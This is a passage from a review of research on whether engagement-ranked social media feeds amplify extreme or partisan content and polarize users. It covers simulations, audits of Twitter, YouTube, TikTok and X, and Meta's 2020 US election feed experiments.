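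Their own music recommender, which they tested on logged data rather than live listeners, looks ahead to the end of an unbroken run of recommended tracks. It uses a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward ten tracks away counts for 35% of its value and one thirty tracks away for 4%. In the example of the left-wing user, all later recommendations together would count as at most nine. Showing the right-wing article would lose 0.30 clicks and later gain at most 0.18, so a system with this discount factor wouldn't show it.

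A horizon of a few hours could at most reward a system for putting someone in a certain mood or feeding a new interest for an evening. So the systems that companies have described give little support to the strong form of Russell's claim. But companies disclose only some of their systems. The argument would be much more relevant to a system rewarded for bringing people back next week or next month, which is the sort of goal in TikTok's leaked document. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice.

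### When the most active users set the ranking

A feed could also make people's reading more extreme without any planning. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested a ranking that just counts what earlier users did, both in simulation and on people.

In their first experiment, 432 Americans each saw four lists of ten articles in random order. Each list covered one news event, on gender policies, vaccination, immigration or climate change. Participants clicked on one article per list and said whether they would like or share it. An article got about 9% more clicks than an equivalent one just below it, so the top position got roughly twice as many clicks as the bottom one. Participants also preferred articles that matched their own politics. Those at the political extremes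 were the most willing to like or share what they had read, at 47% to 50%, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

The team put these figures into a model in which each click adds 1 point to an article's popularity and a like or share adds another 100. Extreme users, who like or share half the time, add an average of 51 points per click, while users who do so 35% of the time add 36. Each click by an extreme user therefore counts about 1.4 times as much in the ranking. Personalization gives left-wing, centrist and right-wing users separate lists, so that no group's clicks affect another group's list. In simulations, the extra weight for likes and shares and personalization both increased clicks on extreme articles and widened the gap between what left-wing and right-wing users read. Personalization widened the gap more.

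The second experiment, with 1,534 people, used rankings that changed as participants clicked. Some saw a common list ordered only by clicks, and others saw a personalized list that gave weight to likes and shares. The personalized list led left-wing and right-wing participants to click about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. In the list for right-wing users, the average position of far-right articles moved up from 7.7 to 3.2. Centrists' clicks didn't change significantly.

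This experiment is better evidence than a simulation alone because real people made the choices, but their clicks weren't independent, since each person's clicks altered the list that the next person saw. The independent units were the 24 separate lists, three for each combination of topic and ranking, which is too few for a significant result. The pattern did hold when the team grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. The experiment also changed personalization and the reward for likes together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. It measured clicks on contentious news by people who had to choose something, and didn't test whether anyone's opinions changed.

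### A network of simulated partisans

Larooij and Törnberg's conclusion in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) seems to point the other way. They simulated 500 users with profiles based on respondents to an American election survey, and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to make the users' decisions. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about news stories, reposted each other and chose whom to follow.

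In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, about 92% of the links users formed were with their own party. The top 10% of users ended up with 75% to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, because people repost what provokes them and reposts bring new followers.

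But half of each timeline in this basic version consisted of strangers' posts, chosen largely for how often others had reposted them, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The version that showed strangers' posts newest first is a fairer test of the conclusion. Partisan clustering was no lower there, so it doesn't seem to depend on ranking. But attention became much less concentrated. Inequality in followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51 on the Gini index, where 0 means that all users have the same number of followers and 1 means that one user has them all.

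Larooij and Törnberg tested this and five other proposed fixes:

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Strangers' posts newest first | 56 | More partisan users gained influence |
| Favor posts with few reposts | 132 | No effect on clustering |
| Favor posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favor empathetic and well-reasoned posts | 168 | Partisans lost much of their advantage, and clustering fell slightly |
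| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

They regard the effects as upper limits, since no company would adopt such extreme versions. But the four ranking changes applied only to the five posts from strangers in each timeline of ten, so reordering the whole feed might have larger effects. Field tests with real users, covered later, are better evidence on bridging content.

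The results on partisan influence conflict with those of D'Ignazi and colleagues, who found that rewarding engagement helped extreme content. The findings probably differ because the teams modeled users differently. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured how much more often people with extreme views like and share posts. The other simulation used a language model to generate partisans' behavior, which may have exaggerated their loyalty to their own side. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with two other language models, but all three may reproduce the same stereotypes.

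Researchers have begun to check simulated users against people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), written partly by researchers at Meta, showed 13,835 simulated users real posts from X and tested three ways to increase their engagement with verified news. Moving news up the feed worked best. The team compared another method, adding news posts, with a similar experiment on people. The effects went in the same direction and were similar in size relative to the amount of news added. Such simulations are therefore useful for choosing what to test next, though the team had no human comparison for moving news up the feed.

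A simulation shows what follows from the behavior its designers assume, but behavior on a real platform keeps changing. The ten articles in each of D'Ignazi and colleagues' lists stayed the same throughout, whereas European political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted to suit its 2018 formula. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares platforms to road networks, where adding a road can slow all the traffic. Finding out what a particular feed does to its users requires records of what it showed them or an experiment that changes the feed.

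## What audits find that feeds amplify

An audit records what a feed shows people and compares it with a baseline, such as a chronological feed. Some researchers collect the feeds of volunteers, others run automated accounts, and a few have had access to a platform's own data. Feeds change often, so an audit describes one platform in one period.

### Politicians on Twitter in 2020

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared a random 1% of users whom Twitter had kept on the chronological timeline with a random 4% who had the ranked one. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter.

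The researchers counted how many people in each group saw tweets between April 1 and August 15, 2020, from 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They expressed amplification as a percentage, where 0% means equal reach in the two groups and 100% means that ranking doubled the reach.

In six of the seven countries, all but Germany, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that ranking favors the extremes.

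The gap appeared only for parties as a whole. When the team compared individual politicians, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose each of four politicians reaches 100 people in chronological feeds and 200 in ranked ones, an amplification of 100%. The two from the first party reach the same 100 people in chronological feeds but have separate audiences in ranked ones, so their party's reach grows from 100 people to 400, an amplification of 300%. The two from the second party have separate audiences in both feeds, so their party's reach grows from 200 people to 400, an amplification of 100%.

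The team also studied links to about six million American news articles. Using one organization's ratings of media bias, they found that ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-wing outlets slightly more than left-wing ones. Using another's, they found that ranking amplified left-wing outlets noticeably less than any other group, with little difference among the rest.

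Twitter assigned the groups at random, so ranking probably caused the extra reach. But the study can't show why the right gained more. Right-wing politicians may have written tweets that drew more replies, their followers may have been more active, or their opponents may have been easier to provoke. A system that ranks by predicted engagement would amplify tweets in any of these cases, even with no political preference built in. The size of the effect is also uncertain. People with chronological feeds saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had retweeted, which probably narrowed the measured difference between the groups. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the feed changed over the years.

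*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that the tilt was still present in the summer of 2023, when X's feed promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. The tilt may not have survived X's switch to a Grok-based ranker in January 2026.

### Anger on Twitter in early 2023

Counting politicians' tweets is a poor way to measure the tone of a feed, so for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked users to judge their own feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without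 being told which feed each came from.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's anger after political tweets | +0.37 SD |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 SD |
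| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants more tweets like this | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants more tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

The effects on anger are large, and the results were broadly similar when the team had GPT-4 judge the tweets instead. Readers reported more happiness after seeing the ranked tweets, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The team had expected them to be happier and less angry, reasoning that people return to a feed they find pleasant.

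The last two rows fit the concern that engagement is a poor guide to what people want. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet participants liked its tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological feed overall, and they liked its political tweets less.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, and readers' views of the two sides did not differ significantly between the two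 feeds. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may well reinforce echo chambers.

The team avoided much of this problem with a small change, putting the less hostile tweets first when scores were tied instead of choosing at random. This sharply reduced hostility without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. But the team had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, and half of them came from Twitter's engagement ranking. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts by opponents that people would be glad to read.

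### The YouTube radicalization dispute

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in *The New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She wrote that its recommendations led viewers from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones. Others called this a rabbit hole or a radicalization pipeline.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large study to look for the pipeline. It sorted political channels into three groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of academics and podcasters who discuss taboo subjects, the "alt-lite", which flirts with white nationalist ideas but disowns them, and the openly white nationalist "alt-right". It then used 72 million comments to track people's movement between groups. Of those who commented lightly on alt-right videos in 2018, 23.3%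 had earlier commented on alt-lite channels but not alt-right ones, and 7.6% had followed the same path from the Intellectual Dark Web. The share who came from ordinary media channels never exceeded 6%.

This is good evidence that some people moved toward extreme channels. But the percentages are shares of the alt-right audience, so they don't show how likely viewers of milder channels were to move. If 230 of 1,000 alt-right commenters had come from an alt-lite audience of 100,000, only about one in 435 of that audience would have moved.

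Comments also can't establish whether YouTube's recommendations had led people there. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined that separately by collecting more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulating people who followed them at random. Starting from alt-lite channels, the simulated users reached an alt-right channel within five steps about 4% of the time if they followed suggested channels, but only about 0.05% of the time if they followed suggested videos. These recommendations weren't based on any viewer's history, and the researchers acknowledged that personalized ones might look completely different.

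YouTube had begun to change its recommendations by then. In 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that people were spending 50% to 70% less time watching such videos from recommendations, depending on the measure.

#### Records of what people watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, mostly before those changes. People who mainly watched far-right news made up about 0.05% of users in a typical month. The far right's share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%.

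About 36% of far-right views came directly after another YouTube video and 8% after the homepage, so by this count recommendations could have prompted at most about 44% of them, compared with 51% for mainstream left-wing videos. Far-right videos were also no more common late in long sessions, as they should have been if each recommendation was a little more extreme than the last. However, 80% of sessions had only one video, and the records didn't include recommendations that people ignored.

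*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension to record both the videos that 1,181 Americans watched and the ones YouTube suggested to them between July and December 2020. It defined a rabbit hole as a viewer following a recommendation to an "alternative" or extremist channel of a more extreme type than the one they were watching, when they subscribed to no channel of that more extreme type. Only 3% of participants ever did this, in 0.01% of their visits to videos.

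Most of the audience had sought out these videos. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. Heavy viewers tended to have expressed hostility toward women in a survey two years earlier. YouTube did help these viewers find more, since 41% of the recommendations beside an extremist video led to another one. The team warns that 3% is a lower bound, that even a small percentage of YouTube's audience is a great many people, and that the most susceptible viewers may have been radicalized before 2019.

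#### Bots that follow recommendations

A sock-puppet audit can isolate the recommender's effect because the researchers decide what each account does. For *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues ran 100,000 such accounts. Each watched 100 political videos with a similar slant for 30 seconds apiece, then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions. This first version of the paper reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content".

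The journal version, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), made more cautious claims. The first video on the homepage matched the account's politics 58% of the time for the most left-wing accounts and 65.5% for the most right-wing ones. But on a scale from −1 to 1, the average slant of matching videos hardly changed over 20 steps, going from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right.

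The share of suggestions that came from channels listed as "problematic" rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. The lists were broad, covering QAnon and white nationalist channels as well as socialist and religious conservative ones. Some 36% of the accounts came across at least one such suggestion. This is consistent with the low rates at each step, since a 2.2% chance at each of 20 steps would produce about the same figure.

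In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had four bot accounts watch the same 60 videos that a real person had watched. One account then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top suggestion. The team did this in early 2023 for 125 viewing histories, most of them heavy in far-right videos.

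The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had watched, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second test, accounts with a far-right history were switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

This design comes closest to separating what YouTube offers from what people choose, but its baseline is debatable. The real person may have found some of their next 60 videos through YouTube's suggestions, so those videos don't show what the person would have watched without a recommender. Also, if a person always picked the most extreme of twenty suggestions, this comparison would make YouTube's recommendations appear to have a moderating effect.

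#### Why the methods disagree

Studies of browsing records measure what people chose, while bot studies measure what people would be offered if they had no preferences. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) showed that the same recommender can appear to amplify extreme content by one method but not by the other. The paper simulated 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right, with a simple recommender that suggests what similar users chose.

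When a simulated user who started with one far-right item picked suggestions at random, as a bot might, the far-right share of suggestions rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users picked by taste, they chose extreme items no more often than they would have from the whole catalog. Most users passed over those items, so the recommender learned to suggest them less. The cause was the items' narrow appeal rather than their politics, so the same would happen with videos about Japanese carpentry. The researchers tried only one set of assumptions and offer the model as a possible explanation, not a measurement of YouTube.

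Counting studies on each side doesn't settle whether YouTube's recommender leads people to extremist content. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that six of seven studies implicated the recommender. One of the six was a report by Chen, Nyhan and their coauthors, who later concluded that YouTube in 2020 was not sending people down rabbit holes.

Once these differences are taken into account, the evidence since 2019 fairly consistently shows that YouTube rarely recommended extremist videos to people who hadn't sought them out, but readily offered more to people who had. The original claim about 2018 is harder to judge. Browsing records from that period show no drift toward the far right within sessions, but nobody recorded the personalized recommendations of a large sample of real users, and it is too late to do so now.

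### TikTok and X around recent elections

TikTok's main feed has no chronological version to use as a baseline, so auditors compare accounts with each other. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) takes this approach. Between April and November 2024, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues ran 323 tests with automated accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account first watched videos favoring one party, and the team then recorded what TikTok recommended.

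Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts that started with Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did. Most of the imbalance came from videos attacking the other party, and it remained after the team adjusted for likes, comments, shares, views and follower counts. But outsiders can't see how long people watch each video, which is probably the most important signal on TikTok. If people watched attacks on Democrats for longer that year, ranking by watch time could have produced the whole imbalance.

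For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2025), Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara ran a similar audit of X with 120 accounts in the weeks around the same election. Left-wing and right-wing accounts both saw more of their own side than they would have from their follows alone. New accounts with no political history saw feeds that leaned right.

The campaign group Global Witness tested TikTok and X shortly before Germany's election in February 2025, using new accounts that followed the four largest parties and their leaders equally. Of the recommended posts that supported a party, 78% on TikTok and 64% on X supported the far-right AfD, which was polling at about 20%. Global Witness used only a few accounts, and the AfD was unusually active on TikTok, so the test can't separate the effect of ranking from the supply of videos. The results differ from the Twitter data of 2020, in which Germany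 was the one country without a significant tilt to the right and the AfD gained less than the moderate parties.

### What feedback teaches people to post

Audits treat the supply of posts as given, but ranking may also change what people write by rewarding some kinds of posts. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden analyzed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Posts about the opposing party got about twice as many shares as posts about the author's own party. Each additional word referring to the other side, such as "liberal" in a Republican's post, was associated with a 67% increase in the odds of a share. These words predicted sharing much more strongly than negative or moral-emotional language did.

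These are correlations, and shares depend both on readers' tastes and on whom the platform shows a post to. The distinction makes little difference to the person posting, since attacking the other side brings attention either way. Stray and colleagues cite similar findings about sensational and toxic posts.

William Brady and colleagues tested whether people learn from such rewards in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They trained software to recognize moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who got more likes and retweets than usual for an outraged tweet tended to express more outrage the next day. The effect was small. If feedback doubled, outrage rose by 2% to 3%. But the effect would probably be larger for a politician whose angry tweet gets fifty times the usual response, and small effects may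 add up over years.

A week of infuriating news might bring a tweet more likes and also prompt more outrage afterward, so the team also ran two experiments with 240 people in all. Participants chose which tweets to post on an imitation of Twitter. Those who received more likes for outraged tweets learned to choose them more often. In the Twitter data, people in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage but responded less to feedback, perhaps because outrage was already normal among the people they followed.

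Brady's team didn't observe the ranking algorithm. The likes came from readers, who could also like tweets in a purely chronological feed. Ranking should strengthen the effect by showing an outraged tweet to more people once it attracts responses, but the team didn't measure by how much.

### Bots, people and persuasion

Bots are crude stand-ins for users. Haroon and colleagues' bots were not logged in and stopped every training video after 30 seconds, which a system built around watch time might treat as a lack of interest. The bots in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' 2023 study compressed months of viewing into two or three days. None of these bots got bored, searched for something else or clicked on a link from a friend. Most studies of real users recorded only desktop browsing, though people use social media largely on their phones.

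Findings also go out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Matej Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits and found that the results often held only for a short time, because both the platform and its videos had changed.

Even a perfect record of what people saw would not show how it affected them. A viewer may watch a partisan video to laugh at it, or may have agreed with it for years. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt right after reading a tweet, but those feelings may have soon passed. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes experiments on an imitation of YouTube in which even heavily slanted recommendations did little to change people's opinions on policy. Those experiments were brief and measured average effects. Because 0.6% of participants accounted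 for most extremist viewing in 2020, a serious effect on that small group would barely change the average.

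## Experiments run with Meta during the 2020 US election

To find out whether a feed changes people's opinions, researchers have to alter some people's feeds and leave others unchanged. A group of academics did this on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 with Meta's help, and published their first four papers in July 2023. The three feed experiments in those papers changed what people saw, sometimes by a lot, but barely changed the attitudes the researchers measured.

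### Who controlled the research

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the following year, announced the project in August 2020 (Facebook, 2020). Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues. The company paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it. The two sides designed the studies together and preregistered them, filing their hypotheses and methods before they had the data. Preregistration makes it harder to hide unwelcome results or to search the data for favorable ones. The academic lead authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta could check drafts for confidential or personal information but could not block publication.

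Meta kept control of the data. Social Science One, which arranges academic access to Facebook's data, specified that only Facebook employees would handle private information. According to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, Meta's employees ran the analyses on the raw user data. The academics could check the code and watch the work through screen sharing.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his conclusions in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he said the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission", should not be a model for others.

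Wagner reported that one research team asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the papers on the feed experiments first. They had told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to show large effects, but experiments were also the quickest to analyze and the easiest to publish in a leading journal.

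The limits on what the academics could test mattered more. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) states that Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds. Wagner says some academics wanted to invent features that might reduce polarization, but Meta wouldn't agree. The experiments therefore removed or demoted things Facebook already had.

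### Three altered feeds

Facebook showed 14.6 million users an invitation to take part in the project, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Participants in the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user, so the researchers weighted the attitude results to represent ordinary users better.

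The treatments ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Each of the three Facebook experiments had about 23,000 participants, and a parallel test of the chronological feed on Instagram had 21,000. To classify the sources participants saw, the researchers used Facebook's estimate of each user's politics, from 0 for left-leaning to 1 for right-leaning, and scored each page or group by the average estimate for its audience. A source counted as like-minded if it was clearly on the user's side politically, and as opposing if it was clearly on the other side.

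| Facebook feed | Posts from like-minded sources | Posts from opposing sources | Time on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | Much less |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | About 5% less |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | No significant change |

The chronological feed showed people fewer posts from both political sides and more from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. Uncivil content fell by almost half on Facebook, but political content rose, and content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. People used both platforms much less and spent some of that time elsewhere. Over the study, TikTok use rose by 36%, or about 2.2 hours, and YouTube use by 20%, or about 5.6 hours.

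The second treatment removed every post that a friend, page or group had reshared. This greatly reduced the amount of political news in the feed, including news from untrustworthy sources, and people clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about current events, by about 0.07 standard deviations, although the researchers were unsure whether this would hold for Facebook users in general. Andrew Guess, the Princeton political scientist who led this experiment and the chronological one, explained that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones, so removing reshares removes more good information than bad.

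Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo-chamber theory. They pushed posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups as far down the feed as they could without leaving some people with almost nothing to read. On a typical day, the average participant saw 92 of these posts instead of 143. Posts from sources on neither side filled much of the space. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed. Participants were also more likely to click on, like or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

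The fourth paper was an observational study of about 640,000 links to political news in the feeds of 208 million American adults. It measured segregation as the conservative share of the audience for the outlets a typical conservative sees, minus the same figure for a typical liberal. The result was about 0.35, as it would be if those shares were 70% and 35%. Audiences were more separate for the links people saw than for all the links their friends, pages and groups had posted, and most separate for the links they clicked on or shared. Ranking and users' own choices could both narrow the audience at each step, and the ranking depends on users' earlier choices, so these data can't show how much each contributed.

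Far more outlets and stories had almost entirely conservative audiences than almost entirely liberal ones, and most sources of misinformation had mainly conservative readers. News shared by pages and groups had more politically segregated audiences than news shared by friends. The links studied made up only 3.9% of what people saw on Facebook.

### Almost no change in attitudes

None of the three treatments significantly changed affective polarization, views on issues or the other main political attitudes surveyed. Switching to a chronological feed did not change political knowledge or turnout either.

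Any average effects were probably too small for the experiments to detect. Guess's team calculated that the chronological feed experiments could detect an effect on affective polarization of 0.032 standard deviations (SD) or more. Nyhan's team calculated a threshold of 0.019 SD for their own experiment. Seven of the eight main estimates from Nyhan's experiment were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, which was less precise, was that people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology more consistently, by 0.056 SD. Nyhan's team could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures. They also tested for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or heavy exposure to political posts, and found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons.

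These experiments were sensitive, but they could still have missed small effects. For example, the 0.027 SD reduction that Stray and colleagues found is slightly smaller than the smallest effect the chronological-feed experiments were designed to detect.

Later papers from the project follow the same pattern. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports no detectable effects from removing political advertisements for six weeks, in a study of about 63,000 people. In another arm, the researchers paid people to deactivate their accounts. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed posts by sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. Participants saw about 70% less from these sources, but their beliefs and attitudes did not measurably change, even among those who had previously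 seen the most.

The 70% cut removed only about three of the 250 posts that a typical Facebook participant saw each day. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher who was not involved, gives this figure in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). He adds that a source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice, so misleading posts from other sources stayed in the feed.

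### The emergency measures

The control group was supposed to have Facebook's ordinary feed, but Facebook changed that feed during the study. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the chronological-feed paper had not mentioned these measures.

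Using a separate set of Facebook data on news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from November 3, 2020, to early March 2021 than in the surrounding months. They argued that this could explain a considerable part of one of the paper's main findings, that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Without this explanation, readers might conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

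A rough calculation suggests that the measures explain only part of the gap. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. Suppose the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's total by 24% throughout the study and had not affected the chronological feed. Without them, the ranked feed would have had 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78 posts, still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The measures took effect more than a third of the way through the study, so the remaining gap would probably be larger. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and that a surge of election falsehoods may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

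Guess's team acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but didn't tell readers that the system had changed partway through the study. Preregistration could not prevent such a change, because it commits only the researchers to a plan. Bagchi and colleagues observe that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 measures began or what each one did.

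The criticism weakens the results on attitudes less. People with chronological feeds saw considerably more content from untrustworthy sources than the control group, but did not become measurably more polarized. However, if Facebook's usual ranking was more divisive than the version it ran that November, the experiment would have missed the difference.

### Three months at the end of a campaign

By the fall of 2020, most participants had used Facebook for years and had been hearing about Donald Trump and Joe Biden from many sources. Wagner told Hendrix that an election is probably when researchers are least likely to find a reduction in polarization. Ideally, he said, they would have started almost two years earlier and treated some people at the beginning of the campaign and others at the end. The project only started in the spring of 2020, and the academics had to rush to design the studies.

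Small effects might also accumulate. If a ranked feed added 0.02 SD to polarization every three months, and each increase lasted, the total after ten years would be 0.8 SD, which is very large. No three-month experiment can rule this out. But these results don't show that effects build up, and the effects of political messages usually fade. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference in effects between people who had recently joined Facebook and those who had been there for years, which is weak evidence against the idea that long-time users had stopped responding.

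Removing something from a feed also doesn't necessarily reverse the effect of adding it. Nyhan and colleagues decided for ethical reasons not to show anyone more like-minded posts, and they acknowledge that an increase might raise polarization more than a decrease lowers it. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), the researchers who ran a later experiment on X suspect that early exposure to an algorithm has a lasting effect on people's behavior, which switching it off doesn't undo.

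### One person's feed at a time

The experiments changed the feeds of individual participants and left everyone else's unchanged. One experiment demoted like-minded sources in the feeds of about 11,700 people, or one in 20,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States. If these participants were scattered at random, someone with 300 friends would have had only a 1.5% chance of having a friend who received the same treatment.

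Like a platform's own A/B tests, the experiments could not detect effects that reached both groups through what other people write and say. Suppose ranking leads politicians, news outlets and friends to be more hostile, and this makes everyone 10 points colder toward the other party on the feeling thermometer. Suppose also that reading a ranked feed makes a person 1 point colder still. Compared with a world without ranking, the control group would be 11 points colder and the chronological-feed group 10 points colder. The experiment would measure an effect of 1 point, when the full effect was 11.

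Reshares also carried posts from ranked feeds into chronological ones, as retweets had on Twitter. Iyer reports that the researchers listed this as one possible reason for their result.

Stray and colleagues expect that a less divisive algorithm would do more good if a whole platform adopted it, because friends would influence each other and creators would have a reason to change what they post. That is plausible, given what European parties told Facebook about its 2018 formula, but nobody knows how large this additional effect would be. It could even be negative, since outlets could get more attention just by posting more often if every feed were chronological. A platform could learn more by switching the feeds of whole towns or circles of friends at once, though people in every town would still watch the same national news.

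### What the null results support

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the results as good news for the company. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023) wrote that the findings added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone" cause harmful affective polarization. The word "alone" makes this claim easy to defend, since hardly anyone thinks social media is the only cause. He also made the much broader claim that there was little evidence of meaningful effects on political attitudes. The journal *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

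Just Security's *The Meta Studies* reports Brendan Nyhan's more modest view that some proposed fixes may be less promising than people had hoped. Garcia's (2023) *Nature* commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, similarly concluded that the papers show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarization.

The experiments are strong evidence that giving individuals a chronological feed, or showing them fewer posts from their own side, won't make their political views noticeably less polarized within a few months. They also make it unlikely that the order of posts was doing much, week by week, to keep Facebook users polarized in late 2020. They don't rule out that Facebook helped polarize its users, or that changing the algorithm for everyone would make a difference.

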